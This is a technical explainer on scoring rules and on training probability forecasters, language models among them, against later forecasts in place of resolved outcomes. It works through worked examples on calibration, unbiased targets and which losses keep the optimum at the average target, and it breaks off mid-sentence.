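# Training forecasts against later forecasts instead of resolved outcomes: scoring rules with probabilistic targets

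## Forecasts, outcomes and the scores that compare them

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event whose outcome is not yet known, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow or of a rocket reaching orbit by June. Meteorologists, economists, traders on prediction markets and, more recently, language models all produce such forecasts. The usual way to judge a forecast, and to train a model to make better ones, is to wait for the outcome, record a 1 if the event happened or a 0 if it didn't, and compute a penalty from the gap between that number and the forecast. An alternative is to compute the penalty against a later probability for the same event, given by a market, a crowd of forecasters or the same model with more information. A probability used as a training target in place of a 0 or a 1 is called a soft target.

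One small example covers most of the arithmetic. An event has probability 0.3 today. News arriving next month will be bad with probability 2/3, lowering the event's probability to 0.1, or good with probability 1/3, raising it to 0.7. Some time after that, the event occurs or it doesn't.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| y | resolved outcome: 1 if the event occurred, 0 if not | 1 with probability 0.3 |
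| m | true probability given the early information | 0.3 |
| r | true probability given the early and later information together | 0.1 or 0.7 |
| p | early forecast, the probability in training | 0.3 if training succeeds |
| q | later forecast as reported, the training target | equal to r if the later forecaster makes no error |

A developer can observe p, q and, eventually, y, but nobody observes m or r. The difference between q and r matters because next month's market price or model answer may not be the right probability, even for someone who has read the news.

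### Why not wait for the outcome

Training on resolved outcomes works when they are available. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B to forecast real events from information available beforehand, and scored its forecasts only after the events resolved. Compared with the model before this training, its Brier score (the squared error, explained below) improved by 27 percent and its calibration error halved.

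Resolved outcomes are in limited supply because a question about 2035 can't be labelled before 2035. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) calls waiting for events to resolve too slow as a feedback loop for training, and instead generates questions from news articles about events that happened after the model's training data ends. This is faster, but it limits training to events that have already finished. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that many questions worth asking have no outcome yet at the time of training, and that others will never have a clear one, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive impact on English education. No date settles that question, but a forecaster with two more years of evidence could give a better-informed probability.

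A single outcome is also weak evidence of how likely an event was. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight before June 2024. It did, on 14 March, so the label is 1. But nobody could have known that in December, and a model that learns to answer "1" has probably memorised a chance result. They report that training on outcomes for long enough can push a model's forecasts toward 0 and 100 percent. Over many similar events, chance averages out, and Lee and colleagues accept that outcomes are then the better label. They worry about events such as US presidential elections, which happen once every four years and differ each time.

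### Proper scoring rules

Whatever the target, training needs a penalty, and the choice of penalty can affect what forecasters report. The classic treatment is *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. He complained that forecasters facing a badly designed score would hedge or "play the system", and so announce something other than what they thought would occur. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

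The modern name for such a score is a proper scoring rule. Write S(p, y) for the penalty on forecast p when the outcome is y. If the event has true probability m, the expected penalty is

m · S(p, 1) + (1 − m) · S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every m, no report gives a lower expected penalty than p = m, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. This is the two-outcome case of the definition for general outcomes in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), flip the sign and maximise a reward. From here on, lower scores are better.

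The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared error (p − y)². Its expected value is m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p², and multiplying out gives

(p − m)² + m(1 − m).

The second term does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is zero at p = m and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is −log p if the event occurs and −log(1 − p) if it does not (natural logarithms here). Its expected value is −m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p), whose slope in p works out to

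(p − m) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative below m and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest at p = m. Gneiting and Raftery trace this score to I. J. Good in 1952. Minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting statistical models.

With m = 0.3 the two scores come out as follows.

| Forecast p | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
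| 0.01 | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 0.2 | 0.220 | 0.639 |
| 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.950 |

Both columns are lowest at 0.3. Brier's paper contains nearly the same case. It rained on 3 of his 10 occasions, and he calculated that forecasting 0.3 every time would score 0.42, while forecasting 0.2 every time would score 0.44. His figures are twice those in the table because he counted the squared error for "no rain" as well as the one for "rain".

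Many reasonable-looking penalties are not strictly proper. When m = 0.3, the absolute error, |p − y|, has expected value 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who believes 0.3 does best by forecasting 0. Gneiting and Raftery show that the analogous score for continuous quantities, the forecast probability density at the observed value, is also improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Counting a forecast as right whenever it lies on the correct side of one half is proper but not strictly so. At m = 0.3 every p below 0.5 earns the same expected score, so training on this score would not favour 0.3 over 0.01.

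The table also shows that the two strictly proper scores rank bad forecasts differently. Under the Brier score, 0.01 is a better answer than 0.7, but under the log score it is much worse, because the log penalty grows without limit as a forecaster nears certainty about something that turns out false. Strict propriety guarantees only which forecast is optimal, not how the others rank. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data, as long as the forecasts are imperfect.

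The guarantee still holds when a model is trained on many questions, each with its own early information. Waghmare and Ziegel state as a theorem that minimising the average of a strictly proper score across cases leads to the correct conditional probability for almost every value of the inputs. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the answer, conditions that real models don't fully meet.

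It can take more data than one might expect to tell from resolved outcomes which of two similar forecasts is better. Suppose a class of events has a true probability of 0.3, and we compare forecasts of 0.3 and 0.2. The forecast of 0.3 has the better expected Brier score, by 0.01 per question. On any one question, though, 0.2 scores better by 0.05 if the event doesn't happen, and 0.3 scores better by 0.15 if it does, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 independent questions before the expected gap is twice the standard error of the average difference.

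### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that 70 percent of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) note in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that nobody can check the calibration of an individual forecast, because there is only one observation to compare it with.

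Perfectly calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. Across many events like the one in the example, 30% occur, so a forecaster who never reads the news and always answers 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell one event from another. A second forecaster who waits for the news and answers 0.1 or 0.7 is also calibrated and far more useful. The first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is (2/3) × 0.09 + (1/3) × 0.21 = 0.13, where lower is better.

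Waghmare and Ziegel describe a general way to split an expected score that shows the difference. The score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how far the calibrated version of the forecasts departs from the overall base rate), plus the uncertainty in the events. It is 0 − 0 + 0.21 for the constant 0.3 and 0 − 0.08 + 0.21 for the colleague. A third forecaster might read the same news and overreact, answering 0 when it is bad and 1 when it is good. This overconfidence adds about 0.037 of miscalibration, for a total of roughly 0.167. So a badly calibrated forecaster can still get a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one who has no information, although the third forecaster's expected penalty on the log score is infinite.

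Meteorologists call the constant forecast "climatological", after the practice of quoting the historical frequency for the date. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed that such a forecast can pass a calibration check. In each of 10,000 rounds, their simulation drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew an observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution. A climatological forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The standard check records how much probability each forecast placed below the value that occurred; for calibrated forecasts, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They did so for both forecasters, so the check did not distinguish between them.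 Gneiting and colleagues concluded that one should look for the sharpest forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, among those that are calibrated. Brier had already written in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies was not enough to show how useful the forecasts were.

### The averaging rule

It remains to connect the forecast of today with the forecast of next month. In the example the connection is a single line of arithmetic:

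(2/3) × 0.1 + (1/3) × 0.7 = 0.3.

The average of the later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present one. This is no accident of the numbers. Take 300 such events. Bad news arrives for 200 of them, and 20 of those occur. Good news arrives for the other 100, and 70 of those occur. Altogether 90 out of 300 occur, which is 0.3, and it makes no difference to the total whether one counts the events in two groups or in one. Statisticians know the general fact as the law of iterated expectations. In the symbols above,

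E[r | early information] = m.

The rule means that if someone can already tell that next month's news will, on average, raise the probability to 0.4, today's probability should be 0.4. It excludes revisions whose average direction someone could have predicted, but it allows large ones. Here r is never 0.3, and the news always moves the probability by at least 0.2. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) lists statements of the same principle by Goldstein, van Fraassen and Skyrms, from 1983 on.

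Lee and colleagues use this structure to analyze the SpaceX question. They suppose that an initial test in February succeeds with probability π, and that the flight succeeds with probability β after a successful test and α after a failed one. They call (1 − π)α + πβ the "hidden probability" at the question date. Setting α = 0.1, β = 0.7 and π = 1/3 reproduces the running example.

The later forecaster must still have, and use, everything that the early one knew. Wilkinson and Ferro include this condition in their definition of a calibrated sequence of forecasts for one event. They prove that a sequence meets the definition exactly when it forms a martingale with the outcome, 0 or 1, as its last member. A martingale is a sequence in which the expected next value, given the values so far, is the present value. They also cite an earlier result by the economist William Nordhaus, that the successive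 revisions of an efficient forecast average zero and are uncorrelated. A record of forecasts can therefore be checked for problems by testing whether its revisions have these two properties.

Real forecasters can fail this test. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 change their stated confidence between the start and end of a chain of reasoning, on questions that included forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A second model read the reasoning and rated the confidence at each end, and the study regressed the change on the starting value. Under the averaging rule, the slope should be zero. Departures from zero were widespread, and models tended to move further toward whatever they had favoured at the start. The result applies only loosely to later forecasts, because the revisions happened within one answer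 rather than after a month of news, and the confidence figures are a second model's estimates from the text. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model's q behaves like r.

Given the early information, y and r have the same average, m. In the example, y differs from 0.3 by 0.3 or 0.7, while r differs from it by 0.2 or 0.4, so r looks attractive as a training target. Whether q can replace y in practice depends first on whether the expected loss still has its minimum at p = m when the target is a probability instead of 0 or 1. If it does, the next question is how much noise the replacement removes, since a forecast made just before resolution is nearly the same as the outcome. The third question is how much of the error in q ends up in p, since q may be wrong. For example, a market that runs 0.1 too high after either kind of news gives 0.2 or 0.8, which averages 0.4 instead of 0.3. Such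 errors matter even more when each forecast in a long series is trained on the next, as in temporal-difference learning.

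## Which losses and gradients stay right when the target is a probability

A proper scoring rule gives a forecast one penalty if the event happened and another if it didn't. It doesn't define a penalty for a target of 0.1, so developers must extend it to targets between 0 and 1 before they can train on later forecasts. The two standard extensions train the same forecaster, but many other losses that look just as natural train a different one.

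### Two extensions of a scoring rule

The weighted average takes the two penalties that the rule already has and weights them by the later forecast:

S(p; q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

This is the expected penalty on p for an event whose true probability is q. Some authors also call this expected loss a scoring rule, as *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) notes. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example with three classes whose probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The weighted log loss for predictions s₁, s₂ and s₃ is −(0.8 log s₁ + 0.2 log s₂), and only the prediction (0.8, 0.2, 0) minimises it.

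The divergence starts from the weighted average and subtracts the penalty that q would receive if it were the forecast:

d(q, p) = S(p; q) − S(q; q).

Waghmare and Ziegel define the divergence this way for any scoring rule and call the subtracted term the entropy. For a strictly proper rule, the divergence is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

With the Brier score, the same algebra as before, with q in place of m, gives a weighted average of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The entropy is q(1 − q), so the divergence is the plain squared gap (p − q)². With the log score, the weighted average is

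−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy. Subtracting the entropy of q leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The subtracted term doesn't depend on p, so the weighted average and the divergence have the same gradient and are minimized at the same p. Training therefore works the same with either one. Many developers probably never choose between them, because replacing y with q in the code turns (p − y)² into the divergence and the usual log loss formula into the weighted average.

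Substituting a probability q for the outcome y isn't always safe, because a formula that is proper on resolved outcomes can have its minimum in the wrong place on soft targets. The formula −log(1 − |p − y|) equals the log score exactly when y is 0 or 1. With q in place of y, it is neither the weighted average nor the divergence, and in the example, where the right answer is 0.3, its minimum is at 0.167.

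The choice of extension affects how the results should be interpreted. The next table assumes that the later forecaster makes no error, so q is 0.1 or 0.7.

| Score and forecast | Expected score against outcomes | Weighted average against q | Divergence from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, p = 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.080 |
| Brier, p = 0.4 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.090 |
| Log, p = 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.191 |
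| Log, p = 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.212 |

No early forecaster can get any of these losses down to zero. Even someone who had already read the news and answered p = q would have an average weighted Brier score of 0.13, because the q(1 − q) term remains. The same forecaster can have a squared error of 0.08 against next month's forecasts and a Brier score of 0.21 against outcomes. Percentage improvements can also differ between the two measures. Moving a forecast from 0.4 to 0.3 improves the Brier score against outcomes by about 5 percent and the squared error against q by 11 percent, though both fall by 0.01.

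The weighted average matches the outcome score in the table only because the later forecasts average 0.3. If the market runs 0.1 too high, so that its forecasts are 0.2 or 0.8, the weighted Brier score is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.24 for a forecast of 0.4. The worse forecaster then appears to be ahead, and only resolved outcomes would reveal the mistake.

### The best forecast is the average of the later ones

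Consider all the questions that look the same to the early forecaster, and write q̄ for the average later forecast on them, E[q | early information]. The forecaster must give one p for all of them. Because the weighted average contains q only as a multiplier, averaging it over the possible news replaces q with q̄:

E[S(p; q) | early information] = q̄ · S(p, 1) + (1 − q̄) · S(p, 0).

The right-hand side is the expected penalty on p for an event with true probability q̄. By the definition of strict propriety, only p = q̄ minimises it. Switching to the divergence subtracts the average entropy of the later forecasts, which does not depend on p, so q̄ is still the only minimiser.

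This proof needs no derivatives and works for every strictly proper rule. The only property of the later forecasts it uses is their average. Targets of 0.1 and 0.7, in proportions of two to one, train the forecaster to answer 0.3. So do targets of 0.05 and 0.8 in the same proportions, although those overstate what the news implies. The market that runs 0.1 too high trains it to answer 0.4. Whether q̄ equals m depends on the later forecaster, and no choice of loss can make them equal if they differ.

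### The gradient is linear in the target

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of questions and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce that loss. Each batch gives only a noisy sample of the expected loss's gradient, so it matters that these gradients are right on average, as well as that the minimum is in the right place.

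Every proper score for a yes-or-no event comes from a concave curve. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the theorem and credits it to Leonard Savage in 1971. Let H(p) be the entropy, the expected penalty on a forecaster who correctly reports p. When H is differentiable, the score is

S(p, y) = H(p) + H′(p)(y − p).

This is the height at y of the tangent to the curve H at p. The tangent has a height at every point, so replacing y with q gives the weighted average. The divergence is the vertical gap at q between the tangent and the curve.

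Differentiating with respect to p, two of the terms cancel and leave

slope = w(p) · (p − q), where w(p) = −H″(p).

Since H is concave, w(p) is never negative. The target appears once, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on it. w(p) is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score.

Models usually produce log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), and convert them to a probability at the end. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the slopes per unit of log-odds are

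log score: p − q

Brier score: 2(p − q) · p(1 − p).

Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and training uses the log score. Bad news gives a slope of 0.4 and good news a slope of −0.2, for an average of (2/3) × 0.4 − (1/3) × 0.2 = 0.2. Training on outcomes gives a slope of −0.5 in 30 percent of cases and 0.5 in the other 70 percent, which also averages 0.2. In general, averaging the slope over the news replaces q with q̄. If the target is unbiased, meaning q̄ = m, the expected gradient is the same as with resolved outcomes.

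The result holds for networks of any depth. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a parameter is (p − q) times that parameter's effect on z, which depends on the model and the question but not on the target. The slope is therefore linear in the target. Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023) use this linearity in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* to study distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the probabilities from a "teacher" model. A common recipe adds a loss against the true label y, with weight 1 − λ, to a loss against the teacher's probability q, with weight λ. They show that for cross-entropy this sum equals a single loss against the blended target (1 − λ)y + λq. With squared error, the two versions have different values but the same gradient.

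The derivation treats q as a fixed number, so it fails if the same model produces p and q and the program lets gradients flow into the target. It also fails if a later step rescales the loss by an amount that depends on the target, as some reinforcement-learning methods do when they normalise rewards within a group.

Linearity is also necessary, for a loss with a slope at every p. Take a loss with slope g(p, q), and any two targets q₁ and q₂ on either side of p. Mix them in the proportions that make their average exactly p. If the loss always has its minimum at the average, the mean slope there must be zero:

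(q₂ − p) · g(p, q₁) + (p − q₁) · g(p, q₂) = 0.

Rearranging gives g(p, q₁)/(p − q₁) = g(p, q₂)/(p − q₂). This holds for every such pair, so the ratio can't depend on the target, and the slope has to be w(p)(p − q) for some w. Waghmare and Ziegel point to a related theorem about averages that Banerjee and colleagues published in 2005. A quick test for an unfamiliar loss is to differentiate it with respect to p and check that the result is a straight line in q that crosses zero at q = p.

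The factor w(p) is the weight a score puts on decisions with a threshold at p. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes elementary scores, one for each threshold θ, that depend only on whether the forecast is above or below θ. They suit someone who will act if the probability exceeds θ and otherwise do nothing. Adding up elementary scores with weights w(θ) produces a score with slope w(p)(p − y). The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.01 as on one of 0.5.

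The choice between the log and Brier scores affects how quickly a model recovers from a confident mistake. If p is 0.01 and the target is 0.7, the slope per unit of log-odds is −0.69 for the log score and −0.014 for the Brier score. In *TL;DR: why is mean-squared-error used as a NNUE loss function*, Tijink (2026) wrote that training with squared error effectively ignores the examples on which the network is completely wrong. He was discussing the small neural networks that chess engines use to evaluate positions. Both gradients are still unbiased. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they lead to the same forecasts, though a model with less capacity may compromise differently under each.

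### Losses that miss the average

The next table compares several losses on the running example and on a rarer event, for which the later forecast is 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.9 otherwise.

| Loss | Best forecast when q is 0.1 or 0.7 | Best forecast when q is 0.01 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error or cross-entropy | 0.300 | 0.099 |
| Absolute error | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| −log(1 − absolute error) | 0.167 | 0.011 |
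| KL(p‖q), or squared error on log-odds | 0.235 | 0.020 |
| Hellinger distance, squared | 0.265 | 0.038 |
| Absolute error to the power 2.5 | 0.332 | 0.177 |
| Proper score, with q rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.333 | 0.100 |

Under absolute error, the expected loss for p between 0.1 and 0.7 is (2/3)(p − 0.1) + (1/3)(0.7 − p). Its slope is 1/3, so lowering p reduces the loss until p reaches 0.1. Absolute error is minimized at the median of the targets, which here is 0.1, the target that follows bad news. The disguised log score contains the same absolute value. Its expected loss is −(2/3) log(1.1 − p) − (1/3) log(0.3 + p), which is lowest where 2(0.3 + p) = 1.1 − p, at p = 1/6.

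Reversing the arguments of KL gives KL(p‖q), whose slope in p is log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). The average loss is therefore smallest when the log-odds of p equal the average log-odds of the targets. Squared error on log-odds is minimized at the same p, because the mean minimizes squared error. For targets of 0.1 and 0.7, the log-odds are −2.197 and 0.847. Their weighted average is −1.182, which converts back to a probability of 0.235.

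When the targets have a small variance V around q̄, the resulting forecast is approximately

q̄ − V · (1 − 2q̄) / (2q̄(1 − q̄)).

The correction pushes forecasts further from one half, so this loss produces overconfidence, and more of it when the news is more informative. The loss is also very sensitive to extreme targets. If bad news moved the later forecast to 0.001 instead of 0.1, the average target would be 0.234, but averaging log-odds would give 0.013. A single target of exactly 0 makes the loss infinite.

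KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, though a developer couldn't tell that from the name. Squared error is the same in either order. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, a scoring rule's divergence is symmetric only if the rule is a kernel score, and for yes-or-no events the only kernel score is the Brier score, apart from changes of scale and added terms that don't involve p.

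The squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, is 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)) for q and p, up to a constant factor. If A is the average of √q and B is the average of √(1 − q), the expected loss is lowest where p/(1 − p) = (A/B)². Here A is 0.490 and B is 0.815, so p = 0.265. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, within the large family of measures that includes Hellinger distance, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Total variation, also in this family, is |p − q| for a yes-or-no event.

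*A power other than 2.* With |p − q| to the power 2.5, the average loss is smallest when 2(p − 0.1)^1.5 = (0.7 − p)^1.5. Raising both sides to the power 2/3 gives (p − 0.1)/(0.7 − p) = (1/2)^(2/3) = 0.63, so p = 0.332. Powers above 2 give large gaps between p and q too much influence, and as the power grows, the minimizing p approaches 0.4, halfway between the two targets. Powers between 1 and 2 put it between 0.1 and 0.3.

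*Rounding* turns targets of 0.1 and 0.7 into 0 and 1. A model trained with a proper score then learns to forecast the share of ones, 1/3, which happens to be close to the mean of the original targets, 0.3. If the month's news were mild and the later forecast were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the mean would still be 0.3, but rounding would turn every target into 0 and the model would learn to forecast 0.

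Some of these losses do little harm in the running example. A forecast of 0.332 has an expected Brier score against outcomes only 0.001 above the best possible, whereas the forecast of 0.1 that absolute error produces is 0.04 above it. The errors can matter more for the rarer event, where the 2.5 power gives a forecast almost twice the correct one. More training won't fix any of these errors. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) explains that an improper score leads to the wrong probability even with infinitely many observations.

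The same paper mentions that if the mapping from the true probability to the learned one is known and invertible, one can undo it afterwards. With resolved outcomes this works for the 2.5 power. The learned odds are the true odds to the power 2/3, so an event with probability 0.3 gets a forecast of 0.362, which can be converted back to 0.3. With soft targets it generally doesn't work, because the learned forecast depends on how spread out the targets are as well as on their average. For example, when the targets average 0.3, the model learns 0.3 if every later forecast is 0.3, 0.332 if the targets are 0.1 and 0.7, and 0.362 if they equal the outcomes. No formula applied to the forecast alone can recover the average.

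#### Why chess programmers use a power of 2.5

People do train chess engines on soft targets with such a loss, and it can work well. According to Tijink, the usual target is a mix of the game's result and the evaluation from a search through possible moves, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In Tijink's thread, Tomasz Sobczyk, a developer of the engine Stockfish, writes that its networks first used cross-entropy, then squared error, and now a power of 2.5 "with some additional correction factors". He explains that they use whatever works in practice. In *Choice of loss function to train a neural network evaluation*, an earlier discussion on the same forum, Gobbato also got his best network from the power 2.5, but it was only about 2 Elo points better than the one from squared error, which is a tiny difference in playing strength.

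The evidence on cross-entropy is mixed. Tijink found no significant difference between it and squared error in a game related to chess. In the same thread, Cosmo Bobak reported that his cross-entropy network was about 6 Elo points weaker than his squared-error network, with a margin of about 4, over 9,362 games. At that difference, the cross-entropy network would score roughly 49 percent against the other.

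These results are a poor guide to forecasting. Chess programmers select for strong play, which depends mainly on choosing between moves, and an engine can play well with badly calibrated probabilities. Their targets also aren't quite probabilities of an event, because a draw counts as half a win. A more important difference is that the targets vary little for a given position, apart from the game result mixed into them, because a search evaluation depends on the same position that the network receives. When q doesn't vary given the input, every loss in the table except rounding has its minimum at p = q. This also applies to ordinary distillation, where teacher and student get the same input. A forecast made a month later depends on news that the early forecaster can't see, so q varies given the early forecaster's information, and losses that were harmless in distillation are no longer equivalent.

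### Clipping

Programmers often use clipping to keep the log loss from becoming infinite. What clipping does depends on where in the calculation it takes place.

One version moves any forecast below a small limit ε up to ε, and any forecast above 1 − ε down to 1 − ε, before computing the loss. All forecasts below ε then get the same penalty. If the true probability is also below ε, they tie for best, so the score is proper but no longer strictly proper. In terms of thresholds, w is zero below ε and above 1 − ε. Clipping causes a worse problem during training, because the slope is zero throughout the clipped region. If ε is 0.01 and a forecast drops to 0.001, the model gets no correction from that question, even if the right answer is 0.3.

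Another version clips inside each logarithm separately, which caps the penalty at −log ε. This is worse, because it makes the score improper. With ε = 0.01, no penalty exceeds 4.605. If an event has true probability 0.02, reporting 0.02 has an expected penalty of 0.098, but reporting 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.02 × 4.605 = 0.092, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty. The same happens for every true probability between 0 and about 0.027, and symmetrically near 1.

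Clipping the target keeps the score proper, but the model learns the average of the clipped targets. Suppose the later forecast is 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.5 in the remaining one, for an average of 0.005. Raising the zeros to 0.01 makes the average 0.0149, nearly three times the original. For rare events, this could easily be the largest error in the procedure.

Writing cross-entropy in terms of the log-odds z, as log(1 + e^z) − qz, mostly avoids the need for clipping. This expression is linear in the target q and finite for every finite z. Tijink recommends combining the loss with the conversion to a probability for much the same reason.

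### Drawing a 0 or 1 from the later forecast

Some training software accepts only 0 or 1 as a label. A developer can still use a later forecast q, such as 0.7, by drawing a random label that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The label's expected value is q, and the gradient is linear in the target, so the expected gradient is the same as if the target were q itself. Unlike rounding q to 0 or 1, this keeps the optimum at q̄.

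Sampling a label gives up the reduction in noise. In the example, given what the early forecaster knows, the label is 1 with probability (2/3) × 0.1 + (1/3) × 0.7 = 0.3, exactly like the resolved outcome. Its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the variance of q itself is 0.08. The draw adds the remaining 0.13, which is the average of q(1 − q). A sampled label may still be useful because it is available before the event resolves, but it is no more informative for training than an outcome.

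Averaging K independent draws for the same question reduces the variance to 0.08 + 0.13/K, or 0.093 with ten draws. If the software accepts weights, it is simpler to enter the question twice, once with label 1 and weight q and once with label 0 and weight 1 − q. This adds no noise, because the two losses sum to the weighted average S(p; q).

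## What the later forecast must satisfy

A strictly proper score trains the early forecast toward q̄, the average later forecast on questions that look the same to the early forecaster. The true probability on those questions is m, so training leads to the right answer exactly when

E[q | early information] = m.

A later forecast that meets this condition is an unbiased target. Since m is also the average outcome given the early information, the condition means that q is, on average, neither too high nor too low as an estimate of y, whatever the early information is.

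Economists need the same condition when they judge forecasts of things they can't measure exactly. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) uses the example of economic growth, which statistical agencies estimate from incomplete records and later revise. It calls unbiasedness given the earlier information a natural assumption, because otherwise the average measurement error would be predictable. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2021) proves that replacing the outcome with a proxy that meets the condition doesn't change the expected score difference between any two forecasts, even if both are wrong. An unbiased later forecast can therefore be used to compare early forecasters as well as to train them.

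The later forecast is an unbiased target only if its average error is zero within every group of questions that the early forecaster can recognise. Suppose a market's probabilities are 0.1 too high on political questions and 0.1 too low on an equal number of sports questions. These errors cancel overall, so they would not bias a forecaster that couldn't tell politics from sports. But a language model can tell them apart by reading the question, so it would learn both errors. A more capable model can recognise more groups, so the average error must be zero within more of them.

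### Why the true later probability qualifies

If the later forecaster reports r, the condition holds by the averaging rule, because r takes account of both the early information and the news. Wilkinson and Ferro require each forecaster in a calibrated sequence to use all the information that went into the earlier forecasts, but not everything else available. So a later forecaster could ignore half of the month's news and still provide an unbiased target, as long as she interpreted the rest correctly and still used the early forecaster's information.

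### Calibrated later forecasts can be biased

Training toward a perfectly calibrated later forecast can make early forecasts worse. Suppose half of the questions in a training set have a true probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and the early forecaster can tell which is which. The later forecaster can't, and always answers 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated because half of the events occur. Training toward this answer moves the early forecasts from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5, and their expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25.

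Statisticians have separate names for the two properties. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) calls a forecast auto-calibrated if it equals the average outcome given the forecast itself, and conditionally calibrated if it equals the average outcome given some stated body of information. Evaluators usually check auto-calibration, because they seldom know everything the forecaster knew. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) explains that a forecast which makes ideal use of any information set is auto-calibrated. This holds even when the set is empty, as it is for the forecaster who always answers 0.5. A later forecaster can therefore have a perfect calibration plot even if it has none of the information the early forecaster had.

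High accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Take the same two groups of questions, and suppose that good news arrives for 90 percent of the events that will occur and 10 percent of those that won't. A later forecaster who reads the news but has lost the early evidence should answer 0.9 after good news and 0.1 after bad. She is calibrated, and her average Brier score of 0.09 is much better than the 0.16 that the early forecaster can achieve. On the questions with a true probability of 0.2, the news is good 26 percent of the time, so her average forecast is

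0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.308.

Training toward this better forecaster makes the early forecast worse, moving it from 0.2 to about 0.31. If she had combined the news with the early evidence, she would have answered either 0.69 or 0.03, and these average to 0.2 when weighted by how likely each one is.

Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecaster "cross-ideal" if she makes the best use of her own information and of everyone else's. In one of their examples, the outcome follows a normal distribution whose variance changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the variance, and another knows only the distribution it came from. Both make ideal use of what they know, but only the first is cross-ideal. A later forecaster who is cross-ideal relative to the early one reports r, so her forecasts are always unbiased targets. It is hard to verify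 from outcomes that a forecaster is cross-ideal. In a simulation by Strähl and Ziegel, a forecaster who should have passed an existing test of cross-calibration did so in only 11 percent of runs with 10,000 outcomes, and in 85 percent with a million.

### Unbiased later forecasts can be badly calibrated

Suppose that r is 0.6 on every question, and that the later forecaster flips a coin to decide whether to report 0.4 or 0.8. The events occur 60 percent of the time whichever number she reports, so she is badly calibrated and her forecasts don't help tell one event from another. The coin flips add noise to the gradient, but her forecasts average 0.6 whatever the early forecaster knows, so the expected gradient is still right and training leads to 0.6.

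The early forecaster must not be able to predict the coin flip. If the two numbers came from two different markets and the prompt named the market, the model would learn to answer 0.4 for one market and 0.8 for the other.

Errors in reading the news can cancel too. In the running example, a later forecaster who trusts the news too little might move only halfway from 0.3 to the right answer. She would report 0.2 after bad news and 0.5 after good, and

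(2/3) × 0.2 + (1/3) × 0.5 = 0.3,

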